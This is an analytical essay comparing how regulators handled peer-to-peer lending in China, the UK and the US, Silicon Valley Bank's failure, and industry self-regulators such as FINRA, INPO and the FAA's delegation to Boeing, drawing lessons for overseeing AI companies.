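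In July 2023 the authorities fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7.1 billion yuan, just under $1 billion. The fine covered violations in areas such as consumer protection, corporate governance, payments and anti-money-laundering controls, so it was not only a penalty for the lending model. That month Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, down from more than $300 billion at the planned listing. Chinese technology companies in general lost value in those years, so the new rules explain only part of the fall.

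Making Ant share the losses was a sensible response to a real problem, but the timing is harder to explain that way. The securities regulator had approved the share sale less than two weeks before the exchange stopped it. Ant's lending model did not change between the two decisions, but Ma gave his speech during that time.

### The United Kingdom

Online lending platforms operated in Britain for nine years before the country had specific rules for them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which had taken over the FSA's job of protecting customers, began regulating the industry in April 2014. It gave existing platforms interim permission to keep trading while it assessed their applications for full authorisation.

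One of these was Lendy, which arranged loans for property development. According to *Lendy Ltd* (2019), a letter from the FCA's chief executive to a member of the House of Lords, Lendy applied for authorisation in March 2016 and received it in July 2018, after four years on interim permission. FCA staff already had concerns about its management and the information it gave investors. They authorised it partly because a refusal might have stopped Lendy from completing a plan to fix those problems and compensate investors.

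Lendy made slow progress, and newly appointed managers soon left. In November 2018 the FCA made it report most payments above £5,000. In January 2019 the FCA put it on a watchlist with weekly reporting. After short-notice visits in April, the FCA took control of its payments. Lendy went into administration, a form of insolvency, on 24 May.

At that point Lendy had more than £160 million of loans outstanding, of which at least £90 million was in default (Alternative Credit Investor, *Investors in limbo after Lendy goes into administration*, 2019). About 10,000 people had money in it, based on figures in Mortgage Solutions' *Lendy loan book significantly worse than expected with unacceptable AML records* (2019). The administrators initially estimated that investors would get back about half their money overall, and between 7p and 100p in the pound on individual loans (*Lendy investors may get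 just half of their money back*).

The FCA's decision to authorise Lendy probably did not cause most of the losses, though it looks bad in hindsight. Most of the damage happened earlier, while Lendy was trading on interim permission. After authorisation, Lendy offered no new development loans and took in little new money.

Another platform, FundingSecure, shows more clearly what could happen during that period. It applied for authorisation in May 2015 as an online pawnbroker with about £4 million of loans. By November 2016, with its application still pending, it had about £77 million and appears to have moved into property development. FCA staff knew it was growing but asked mostly about pawnbroking. They authorised it in March 2017, and it failed in October 2019. The FCA (2025) has since accepted that it should have done more to understand the change and apologised, but it refused to compensate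 investors for their losses, which it blamed on the firm.

In June 2019, eleven days after Lendy failed, the FCA published tighter rules in *Loan-based ('peer-to-peer') and investment-based crowdfunding platforms* (2019). They took effect that December. New retail investors may put no more than 10% of their investible assets into peer-to-peer loans, and must first answer questions testing whether they understand the risks. A platform that sets the interest rate must assess how likely the borrower is to default. Each platform also needs a plan for someone to keep collecting repayments if it fails, and a manual to help whoever takes over.

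Most platforms that commented on the 10% limit called it disproportionate, and some thought it would wrongly suggest that all peer-to-peer loans were dangerous. Investors can also avoid the limit fairly easily. They classify themselves, and anyone who has made two peer-to-peer investments in the past two years can claim to be sophisticated, so two small loans may be enough. The FCA had also asked whether platforms should hold more capital, but most respondents said this would be too burdensome, and the FCA did not require it.

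The rules reduce how much an inexperienced saver can lose, but platforms can still fail. Shojin, a property crowdfunding platform that the FCA regulated, went into administration in March 2026 (Investment International, *Shojin Financial Services enters administration*). Rigby (2026), a Treasury minister, told Parliament in January that the government was still waiting for the findings of an investigation into complaints about the FCA's handling of Lendy.

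### The United States

American regulators used existing securities law. On 24 November 2008 the SEC (2008) ordered Prosper to stop selling unregistered securities. Prosper had arranged about $174 million of loans since January 2006. Borrowers requested three-year loans of up to $25,000, and lenders bid against each other on the interest rate. A partner bank then made the loan, and Prosper sold pieces of it to the winning bidders.

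The legal question was whether those pieces were securities. Under a 1946 Supreme Court decision, people who put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others are buying an investment contract, which is a type of security. Prosper's lenders expected interest and depended on Prosper to run the auctions and collect repayments. They did not know the borrowers' names, so they couldn't collect a debt themselves. The SEC also found that no other regulator adequately protected them against false statements by borrowers, whose jobs and incomes Prosper did not verify.

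Prosper therefore had to register as an issuer of securities, as a company does when it sells shares to the public. It had stopped making new loans in October 2008, and its registration took effect on 10 July 2009, according to a later Connecticut order. It also agreed to pay $1 million to settle with state regulators and to make no sales in any state until it complied with that state's law (NASAA, 2008).

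Registration kept most competitors out. LendingClub spent about six months of 2008 closed to new lenders while it registered. Zopa left the United States that autumn, and a new platform, Loanio, was about to halt as well, according to a blog that followed the industry (*Prosper in violation of SEC; Loanio to halt operations*, 2008). Prosper and LendingClub then dominated the market for years. *Lender Ender*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, complained that regulators were shutting down a business whose personal vetting of borrowers might have prevented some of the worst mortgage lending. But lenders could vet little when nobody had checked a borrower's income, and many of Prosper's early borrowers defaulted.

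The SEC's approach also created a new risk. Before registration, lenders owned a claim on the borrower. Afterwards they owned a note issued by Prosper, so they could lose money if Prosper went bankrupt even while the borrower kept paying. Prosper later moved the notes into a separate company to reduce this risk.

Registration gave the SEC continuing authority over what platforms told investors. Prosper overstated returns to tens of thousands of people for almost two years and paid a penalty in 2019 (SEC, *Silicon Valley Company Settles Fraud Charge for Misstating Returns to Investors*). Detection was slow, but the error was in reported returns and did not involve missing money.

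### Did a stronger state act faster?

| | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early platform | Prosper, 2006 | Zopa, 2005 | Ppdai, 2007 |
| Specific rules or order | November 2008 | April 2014 | August 2016 |
| Lending when they arrived | $174 million by Prosper since 2006 | $2.1 billion in 2014 | $201 billion in 2016 |
| Lending in 2018 | $27 billion | $6.4 billion | $208 billion |

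China closed an entire industry, which neither of the other governments could easily have done. But it took about nine years to write detailed rules, as long as Britain, and another four to close the platforms. Its officials had enough power, but they had poor information about the platforms, too few inspectors and, for years, little wish to stop a business that was supplying credit. This is evidence against the argument, which people sometimes make, that a powerful state can control a new technology quickly because courts, lobbyists and opposition parties can't hold it up.

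Ant is better evidence for the claim, since regulators stopped its $34 billion share sale in a day. But no crisis had begun, so nobody can tell how much harm they prevented. China also regulated generative AI quickly, with rules that took effect in August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared.

The SEC acted early partly through luck, because American law already defined securities very broadly and what Prosper sold happened to fit the definition. The agency was not generally quicker or more alert than other regulators, since it was failing to restrain Bear Stearns in the same years.

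China lost less innovation than the number of closed platforms suggests, because the original model, in which small savers lent to strangers, also faded in Britain and America. LendingClub bought a bank and stopped selling notes to small investors at the end of 2020. Zopa became a bank and closed its peer-to-peer business in 2021. Funding Circle, a British platform that lends to small firms, no longer takes money from ordinary savers, but it extended £2.45 billion of credit in 2025 with committed funding of £2.2 billion from institutions (Funding Circle, *Full Year 2025 Results*, 2026). Online credit assessment survived in all three countries. Chinese borrowers whom banks would not serve probably lost the most, since they had fewer alternatives.

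Several differences between the countries make it hard to credit regulation alone for the results. China has more than twenty times Britain's population, so its market was only four or five times as large per person when the rules were introduced. American and British lenders could use established credit records, while China had no universal scoring system for individuals and small firms. Institutions, which are harder to fool than households, supplied more of the money in Britain and the United States. The available loss figures also measure different things, since those for China count unpaid debts and the one for Britain is an administrator's estimate for a single firm.

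Huang attributes much of the difference to the number of platforms and to guarantees, which he says the leading American and British platforms never gave. This slightly overstates the contrast, since some British platforms, including Lendy, had provision funds. Regulation also helped keep the number of American platforms small, because the SEC's registration requirement discouraged entry.

Even so, his practical advice is sound. A regulator that can examine only a few firms should let in only a few until it has more staff, for example by requiring separate bank accounts and strictly enforcing this. That would reduce competition. Restricting platforms to matching lenders with borrowers would also prevent them from trying safer ways of doing what banks do, as Amaral notes in *Digitalisation in finance*. The FundingSecure case suggests a less restrictive safeguard. The FCA could have let the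 firm keep trading on interim permission but capped its loan book until somebody had examined the new business.

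## Silicon Valley Bank and the capacity of supervisors to act

FundingSecure's loan book grew almost twentyfold before British regulators examined its new business. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology companies, also outgrew its supervision, although the Federal Reserve had been examining it for more than twenty years. When SVB failed on 10 March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings (formal notices that a bank must fix a particular problem), about three times as many as similar banks.

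The Federal Reserve published a review of the failure seven weeks later. Staff who had not directly supervised SVB wrote it, with full access to the internal record. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) cautions that they worked quickly and with the benefit of hindsight.

### How safe bonds endangered the bank

SVB's customers were mostly young companies that deposited the money they raised from venture capital funds. These deposits grew rapidly during the technology boom, and SVB's assets rose from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, about 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with 41% at other large banks, excluding the very biggest.

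SVB put much of the money into long-term bonds backed by the government or its housing agencies. These bonds almost never default, but they lose value when interest rates rise. Suppose a bond has six years left and pays 1.5% a year. Once new bonds pay 4.5%, $100 of the old bond is worth about $84.50. A bank with $100 of assets, including $55 of these bonds, would lose about $8.50, which could be more than its capital.

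Accounting rules hid most of this loss. A bank that intends to keep a bond until it matures can record it at its original cost, and SVB classified 78% of its securities that way. Its common equity was 12% of risk-weighted assets, above the 10% average for comparable banks, because the ratio did not include the fall in the bonds' value. In 2022 interest rates rose quickly and investment in technology companies slowed, so customers drew down their deposits while the bonds were losing value.

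SVB had exceeded its own limit on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. The limit applied to an estimate of how a rise in interest rates would change the long-term value of everything the bank owned and owed. In April 2022 its managers assumed that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer, which improved the estimate without changing the bank's assets. They also removed hedges that would have paid out as rates rose, because they were more worried about losing income if rates fell.

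### What supervisors knew, and when

The Federal Reserve sorts most banks by size. It applied its stricter large-bank supervision to banks with more than $50 billion of assets until July 2018, when it raised the threshold to $100 billion. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* calculates that the change delayed stricter supervision of SVB by at least three years.

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
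|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | SVB kept exceeding its own limit on interest-rate risk | Raised problems informally in annual examinations |
| February 2021 | SVB had passed $100 billion of assets | Moved it to the large-bank category and began forming a new team |
| May 2021 | Risk management had several weaknesses | Rated liquidity "strong" and management "satisfactory" |
| November 2021 | SVB's liquidity stress tests and emergency funding plan had basic flaws | Issued six findings but postponed new ratings |
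| May 2022 | The board, risk managers and internal auditors were not doing their jobs well | Issued three urgent findings |
| August 2022 | SVB was failing its own liquidity stress test | Downgraded its management, but still rated liquidity satisfactory |
| November 2022 | SVB's model predicted rising interest income while income was falling | Issued the first formal finding on interest-rate risk |
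| December 2022 | Customers had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year | Sent a memo to senior officials |
| February 2023 | SVB had "significant safety and soundness risks" | Mentioned it in a briefing to the Federal Reserve's Board |

The new team considered a downgrade in late 2021 but decided it lacked enough support for one, partly because the previous team had called SVB satisfactory only a few months earlier. The Board's staff then allowed a six-month delay so the team could gather more evidence.

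SVB's liquidity stress test gave supervisors a clearer chance to act. From July 2022, SVB had to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress, as measured by its own test. At the end of August it was about $18 billion short. SVB called this an "operational" shortfall, meaning that it had the assets but had not arranged to turn them into cash quickly enough, and supervisors accepted the description. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* concludes that SVB was apparently breaking a binding rule and that supervisors should have ordered it to raise more cash immediately. In October SVB changed two assumptions in the test, which reduced the amount it needed by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew about the change but planned to look into it in 2023.

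Supervisors also postponed a full examination of interest-rate risk from 2022 to the third quarter of 2023. After the August downgrade, they began drafting an agreement that would commit SVB to fixing its main weaknesses. It was still a draft when the bank failed almost seven months later.

The large number of findings may have made the important ones harder to see. By a count of the Federal Reserve's published list, 13 of the 31 findings concerned computer systems, data or information security, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest-rate risk.

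### The run and the guarantee

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, which would have brought the two-day total to about 85% of its deposits. California's banking regulator closed SVB that morning. Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008, or about $1.2 billion a day.

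SVB could not borrow enough to survive. The Federal Reserve lends to banks against good collateral through its discount window, but SVB had pledged little collateral there, had not tested the process in 2022 and could not transfer its bonds there in time. The reviewers thought better preparation would probably not have saved the bank, though it might have made the failure more orderly.

On 12 March the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guaranteed all deposits at SVB and at Signature Bank, which New York's regulator had closed that day. Deposit insurance normally covers up to $250,000 per customer, so the authorities had to use a legal exception for systemic risk. The Federal Reserve also began lending to other banks against the full face value of their bonds, even where the market price was much lower.

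Supporters called the decision to protect all deposits an orderly way to handle the failure. Customers could pay their staff on Monday, while shareholders and many bondholders lost their money. The FDIC later recovered the cost of protecting uninsured deposits through a special levy on other banks. Critics called the decision a bailout of wealthy companies and investors who had chosen to keep millions of dollars in one bank, and warned that large depositors would now expect the same protection at any bank.

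The critics are right that uninsured depositors escaped losses they would have shared under the normal rules. But leaving them exposed could have spread the panic to more banks, and even with the guarantee, First Republic Bank failed on 1 May. In a letter published with the Federal Reserve's (2023) review, Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, concluded that a bank's distress can spread even if the bank is neither extremely large nor closely connected to others. Paech argues that the authorities already had the legal mechanisms in place, but they had to decide over a weekend that SVB was systemically important.

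### Weak rules, slow supervisors or a fast run

A 2018 law let the Federal Reserve relax its requirements for banks of SVB's size, which it did in 2019. The reviewers calculated that under the older rules SVB would have been 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. A shortfall in a standard ratio is harder to dismiss than one in a bank's own test. According to the Federal Reserve, SVB would have passed the reduced version of the ratio every month up to its failure.

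Other parts of the old rules would have helped less. They would have reduced SVB's capital by $1.9 billion by counting its losses on some bonds, but not on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity. SVB would also have taken the Federal Reserve's stress test sooner. But the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that the severe scenario for 2022 assumed very low interest rates, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds. The reviewers' comparison also assumes that SVB would have grown just as much under stricter rules, but it might have stayed small enough to avoid some of them.

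The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* criticises the review for blaming the 2018 law instead of inflation and the Federal Reserve's own rate increases. Higher rates did cause the losses, but every American bank faced the same increases, and most had fewer long-term bonds and steadier depositors than Silicon Valley Bank.

The review also describes how supervisors' work changed after 2018. Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising them, although no formal policy required it. In 2021, for example, they dropped a planned enforcement agreement about SVB's technology because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog calls the conclusions about supervisory culture the most interesting in the review but also the most "nebulous".

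A second review has reached a different conclusion about the cause. Michelle Bowman, who became vice chair for supervision in 2025, commissioned it from the consulting firm Starling because she considered the first review rushed and too narrow. Bowman (2026) announced the initial results on 18 September in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022. It attributed their delay to unclear authority and a long-standing fear of acting without certainty. It found that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Randal Quarles, Bowman's predecessor during Donald Trump's first term, had caused the delay.

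Starling's independence is in dispute. Members of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) wrote in June that the firm appeared to be "deeply connected" to Quarles, who designed the 2019 changes. Campbell (2026) explains in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that Starling's first report reassesses three earlier government reviews instead of presenting new evidence.

Quarles left in October 2021, before the worst of the deterioration, but examiners may have kept the habits they learned under him. However, the SEC's staff hesitated over Bear Stearns and the FSA's over Northern Rock long before 2018, so the new policy can't be the whole explanation. The policy seems most likely to have worsened an existing reluctance to act. Both reviews agree that supervisors saw serious problems and acted too slowly.

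The record also partly supports critics of examiners' priorities. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors had concentrated on process and minor risks while failing to enforce liquidity rules that already applied. The list of findings and the $18 billion shortfall are consistent with this criticism.

Some people instead blamed the speed of the run, which the depositors' shared investors explain better than social media does. A few venture capital funds could warn hundreds of companies by phone or private message. Barr thought social media and instant withdrawals might have changed how quickly banks can fail, but Starling's review found no evidence that social media had started or accelerated the run. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that 96% of the online discussion came after failure had become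 inevitable.

No supervisor could have arranged new funding for SVB on 9 March. But supervisors had issued the six liquidity findings sixteen months earlier, which left enough time to make the bank sell bonds, raise capital or prepare to borrow. Slow supervision therefore explains more of the failure than the speed of the run does. The weaker liquidity rule was the second most important cause, because the old rule would have forced even hesitant supervisors to respond.

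Investors did little better. At the start of March, 12 stock analysts recommended buying SVB's shares, 11 recommended holding them and one recommended selling. The rating agencies had kept its ratings stable since 2015. Some traders had been betting against the shares since April 2022, but the bank did not try to raise capital until it was too late.

### Which part of supervisory capacity failed

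SVB's supervisors were short of staff until 2021. The hours they spent on scheduled work at the bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. The Federal Reserve's total supervision workforce shrank by 3% from 2016 to 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. After SVB joined the large-bank category, the San Francisco Reserve Bank planned to expand its team from about 8 people to 20, and had 15 by December 2022.

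The examiners also lacked skill at first. They came from the pool that covered small and regional banks, and one person might have two or three weeks to review interest-rate risk, the bond portfolio and liquidity. They relied on a standard measure that treated SVB's large uninsured deposits as stable funding. The new team brought in liquidity specialists, who found the basic flaws the first time they examined the bank. But supervisors still gave interest-rate risk too little expert attention in 2022.

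Supervisors had most of the relevant information, including SVB's stress-test results, the limits it had broken and monthly reports on its deposits. But they lacked a thorough analysis of how rising interest rates and nervous depositors could combine.

Supervisors had the legal power to do much more than they did. They could have cited SVB for breaking the 30-day liquidity rule and sought an enforcement action restricting its risk-taking while it fixed its problems. But their power had gaps. SVB would not have faced the Federal Reserve's own stress test until 2024 because of long transition periods, and formal penalties for a bank of its size needed approval in Washington.

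The clearest failure was in supervisors' willingness to act, and the way the Federal Reserve organised supervision made this failure more likely. The San Francisco Reserve Bank formally decided SVB's ratings, but in practice it sought agreement from the Board's staff, who also graded its performance as a supervisor. Examiners who disagreed with the Board's staff were therefore disagreeing with the people who assessed their employer. In 2022 the Board's staff rated San Francisco's large-bank supervision "strong". Some people propose placing supervisors inside AI companies, which would give supervisors better information but would not by itself make them more willing to act on it.

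### Evidence from other banks

One bank's failure can't show how much difference supervision makes in general. Comparing banks that receive more supervision with those that receive less can also mislead. Supervisors spend more time on troubled banks, so the most closely watched banks may look the riskiest. Researchers have therefore looked for cases in which the amount of supervision changed for reasons other than a bank's troubles.

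In the 1980s, the federal regulator of savings institutions moved a regional office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, and most of the office's supervisory staff quit instead of moving. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of 48 left, and that two field agents remained to watch almost 500 institutions. In 1986 the regulator sent in 250 staff from other districts for six weeks of intensive examinations.

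In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) compared the affected institutions with others that faced the same federal rules but kept their supervisors. The affected institutions made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. More of them failed, and their failures cost more because the regulator took longer to close them. In an earlier version of the paper, Kandrac and Schlusche reported that the extra risk-taking stopped after the outside examiners arrived.

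The main strength of the design is that the move had nothing to do with how risky the institutions were. The regional economy is harder to account for because a downturn can increase risk and reduce supervision at the same time, as Manela (2018) notes in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, a discussion of the research. The collapse in the oil price in 1986 hurt Texas badly, so some lenders might have become more cautious even without the new examiners. Losing almost all supervision is also an extreme change, so we can't tell from the results what a 10% cut would do.

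*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares banks that receive different amounts of supervisory attention. Each Federal Reserve district gives its largest banks extra attention, but a bank that ranks near the top in one district might rank only in the middle in another. The study matched top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. The top-ranked banks had less risky loans and less volatile results, and their performance fell less in downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less. The findings on growth and earnings matter because banks often argue that close supervision holds them back. However, matching can account only for differences that researchers can measure, and a district's most prominent banks may be more cautious for reasons other than supervision.

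More attention may not help if the supervisor is lenient. Many state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule, so the same bank receives ratings from both. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) used this rotation and found that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners. This is good evidence that the examiner affects the rating, because neither the bank nor its regulators choose whose turn it is. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures, but this is weaker evidence that leniency causes failures, since states also differ in their economies and industries. A stricter examiner may also improve a bank's safety less than the ratings suggest, if the main effect is to make the bank admit its losses sooner.

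### Narrower supervision in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, told staff that the Board's supervision division would shrink by about 30% by the end of 2026. Most examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks, so the cut falls mainly on staff in Washington, who set policy and review decisions.

Under operating principles published in November 2025, examiners should concentrate on material financial risks. They should issue a finding only if the problem, left unfixed, would create a significant probability of greater than normal harm to the bank's finances. Weak procedures or paperwork alone no longer justify a finding. According to Bloomberg's *Federal Reserve to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws*, examiners began reviewing old findings in early 2026 and were due to decide by the end of July which to remove for not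 meeting the new standard.

Bowman, in *Modernizing Supervision And Regulation*, argues that supervision had drifted towards subjective, politicised or tangential issues and away from the risks that make banks fail. SVB's examiners issued far more findings about technology than about interest rates, which gives her argument some support. A shorter list of findings might have made the dangerous problems harder to ignore.

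But the new test could also have blocked some of the best warnings. Examiners look for weak controls because these are often visible before losses are. The six liquidity findings of November 2021 concerned the design of stress tests, limits and emergency plans at a bank that then appeared to have plenty of cash. An examiner would have struggled to show a significant probability of financial harm until customers began leaving the following year.

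Other parts of the principles raise similar doubts. Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Overhauls Its Approach To Supervision* notes that examiners may not require a bank to place collateral at the discount window in advance, although Starling counts SVB's lack of readiness to borrow there among the main causes of its failure. Examiners may compare several banks only if the benefits exceed the costs. One such comparison was finding further problems with SVB's stress tests when the bank failed in early 2023. Examiners who have rated a bank's audit department satisfactory should also generally accept its word that the bank has fixed a problem. Examiners found in November 2021 that SVB's internal auditors were not overseeing liquidity risk properly, but the bank had already done most of its growing by then.

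The larger worry is that examiners will conclude that pressing banks hurts their careers. Mint's *How Trump’s ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* cites unnamed people who say that supervisors removed or sidelined some examiners after banks complained to Bowman. Daniel Tarullo, who led the Federal Reserve's regulatory work after the 2008 crisis, warns that staff will notice if people who press banks harder get reprimands instead of promotions. Barr has also warned that looser supervision could weaken oversight of the biggest banks. If the accounts of sidelined examiners are accurate, the Federal Reserve is strengthening the same fear of acting that Starling blamed for the delay at SVB.

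Some of Bowman's changes do address that fear. Examiners can now raise unresolved concerns directly with senior officials through monthly reports. On 6 October 2026 she announced that five regional leaders would take charge of supervision, replacing an arrangement based on the twelve Reserve Bank districts. The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says* quotes her complaint that committees had become "a source for plausible deniability". Making one person responsible for a decision is a sensible response to what happened at SVB, where several groups had to agree on each downgrade. The change also gives Washington more control, so a chief who wants lighter supervision can impose it more easily.

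Bowman also plans to raise the asset thresholds for stricter rules and adjust them every five years for inflation and economic growth. According to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026), she argues that fixed thresholds gradually stop reflecting the judgements behind them. This is true for a bank that grows only as fast as the economy, but SVB tripled in size in two years, and a higher threshold would have kept it under lighter supervision for longer. A rule that brought in specialist examiners whenever a bank grew unusually fast would have applied to SVB much earlier, whatever the asset threshold.

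## Industry-run regulators: brokers, nuclear plants, aircraft makers and the proposal for AI

The government examiners who supervised Silicon Valley Bank had little specialist help until 2021. An industry can usually find specialists more easily, because it already employs them and can pay more than the civil service. Some industries therefore have a self-regulatory organisation, a member-funded body that writes and enforces the industry's rules, usually under a public authority. In *Keynote Remarks At FINRA 2026 Annual Conference*, Selig (2026) gives the usual argument for these bodies, that modern markets are too complex and fast-moving for government agencies to oversee alone. He chairs the CFTC, which relies on such a body to police futures brokers.

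An industry that regulates itself may be too lenient. American brokers and nuclear operators have both run their own regulators for decades, with very different results. Aviation regulators went further and let a manufacturer's employees approve much of its own work.

### Brokers and FINRA

Almost every American firm that trades securities for the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body. It oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 people who work for them. The firms pay for it through fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. FINRA's examiners inspect the firms, and its hearing panels can fine brokers, suspend them or expel them from the industry. A broker can appeal to a higher panel inside FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

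FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). The SEC must approve most of FINRA's new rules and can add to or cancel existing ones. It had much less control at first. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Congress left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves in 1934, with the SEC able to step in if needed, and later did the same for other brokers. Enforcement was patchy, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC power over many more of the self-regulators' rules and disciplinary decisions.

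FINRA's board has a large share of public governors in large part because of a scandal at its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). In the early 1990s, prices on the Nasdaq stock market moved in eighths of a dollar. Two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers in most of the big Nasdaq shares they studied almost never quoted odd eighths, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 of these shares and immediately sold them lost at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap had been one eighth. The NASD owned the market and regulated the dealers. In 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had let dealers influence its enforcement and had not acted on evidence of their conduct. It censured the NASD and made it give at least half of its board seats to people from outside the industry.

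Bernard Madoff's fraud exposed a gap in the authority of the brokers' regulator. The NASD regularly inspected Madoff's brokerage firm, and he had been chairman of Nasdaq. He also managed money for clients. When he confessed in December 2008, their statements showed about $65 billion, but he had not bought the shares listed on them. FINRA had authority over brokers but not over investment advisers, and a committee of its own board accepted in 2009 that this had limited what its examiners could do. The committee still thought the examiners had come across facts they should have asked more about. It was harsher about a second fraud, run by Allen Stanford. At least five credible sources had warned the NASD about Stanford's certificates of deposit between 2003 and 2005, but its staff hesitated, partly because they doubted that certificates from a foreign bank counted as securities.

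The SEC also failed to catch Madoff, although it had the authority that FINRA lacked. Its inspector general found that the agency had received six substantial complaints since 1992 and carried out three examinations and two investigations, but never properly checked whether Madoff's trades existed. The case is therefore not evidence that a government agency catches what an industry body misses.

The evidence on everyday misconduct is better because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used these records to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a settled customer complaint or a regulator's penalty, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of that group found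 another job in the industry within a year, so about 72% of offenders were still in the industry a year later. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

The study can't show whether a public agency would have been stricter, because no such agency oversees a comparable group of brokers. But a lack of information doesn't excuse FINRA, since the repeat offenders were in its own database. An honest broker in Ohio loses very little when a dishonest one in Florida cheats a client, so FINRA's members have no pressing reason to demand tougher enforcement.

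### Nuclear operators

Nuclear operators have much more to lose from one another's mistakes. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but utilities nationwide faced new rules, long delays and a hostile public. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and by the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

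About every two years, an INPO team that includes experienced staff from other utilities spends a couple of weeks at each plant. The team watches operators, questions managers and helps INPO grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps its reports confidential so that people will admit mistakes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's regulator, can read them, but the public can't. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected a campaign group's attempt to obtain reports that INPO had given the NRC.

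The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants, requires INPO membership and charges lower premiums to plants with good INPO grades. Federal law gives operators an even more direct financial stake in each other's safety. If an accident does more harm to the public than the operator's own insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country may have to contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

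In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees argues that utilities accepted its inspections because Three Mile Island had convinced them that the worst operator could ruin them all. Many of INPO's early leaders had served in the nuclear navy and brought its strict standards with them. At a yearly meeting, the head of INPO showed the chief executives every company's grade by name, so those with poor grades faced peers whose businesses depended on them doing better.

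Rees doesn't think embarrassment was enough by itself. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's board that senior management was at fault, and the chairman and the president soon left. The board listened to INPO once the NRC had shown that it would close a plant.

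Safety did improve. In 1980 the typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Plants produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and around 90% two decades later. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, so INPO was not responsible for all of this. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that plants also ran about 10% better after electricity deregulation and the sale of many reactors to specialist companies. But most of those sales came after 1999, and shutdowns had already fallen steeply in the 1980s. INPO probably caused a good part of that earlier fall, though nobody can separate its effect from the NRC's, because every American operator joined INPO and had to obey the NRC.

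Both missed a serious danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the company pays their salaries. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 in Boeing's certification unit. By November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

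The MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was pitched too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019 false readings set it off repeatedly, and two airliners crashed, killing 346 people.

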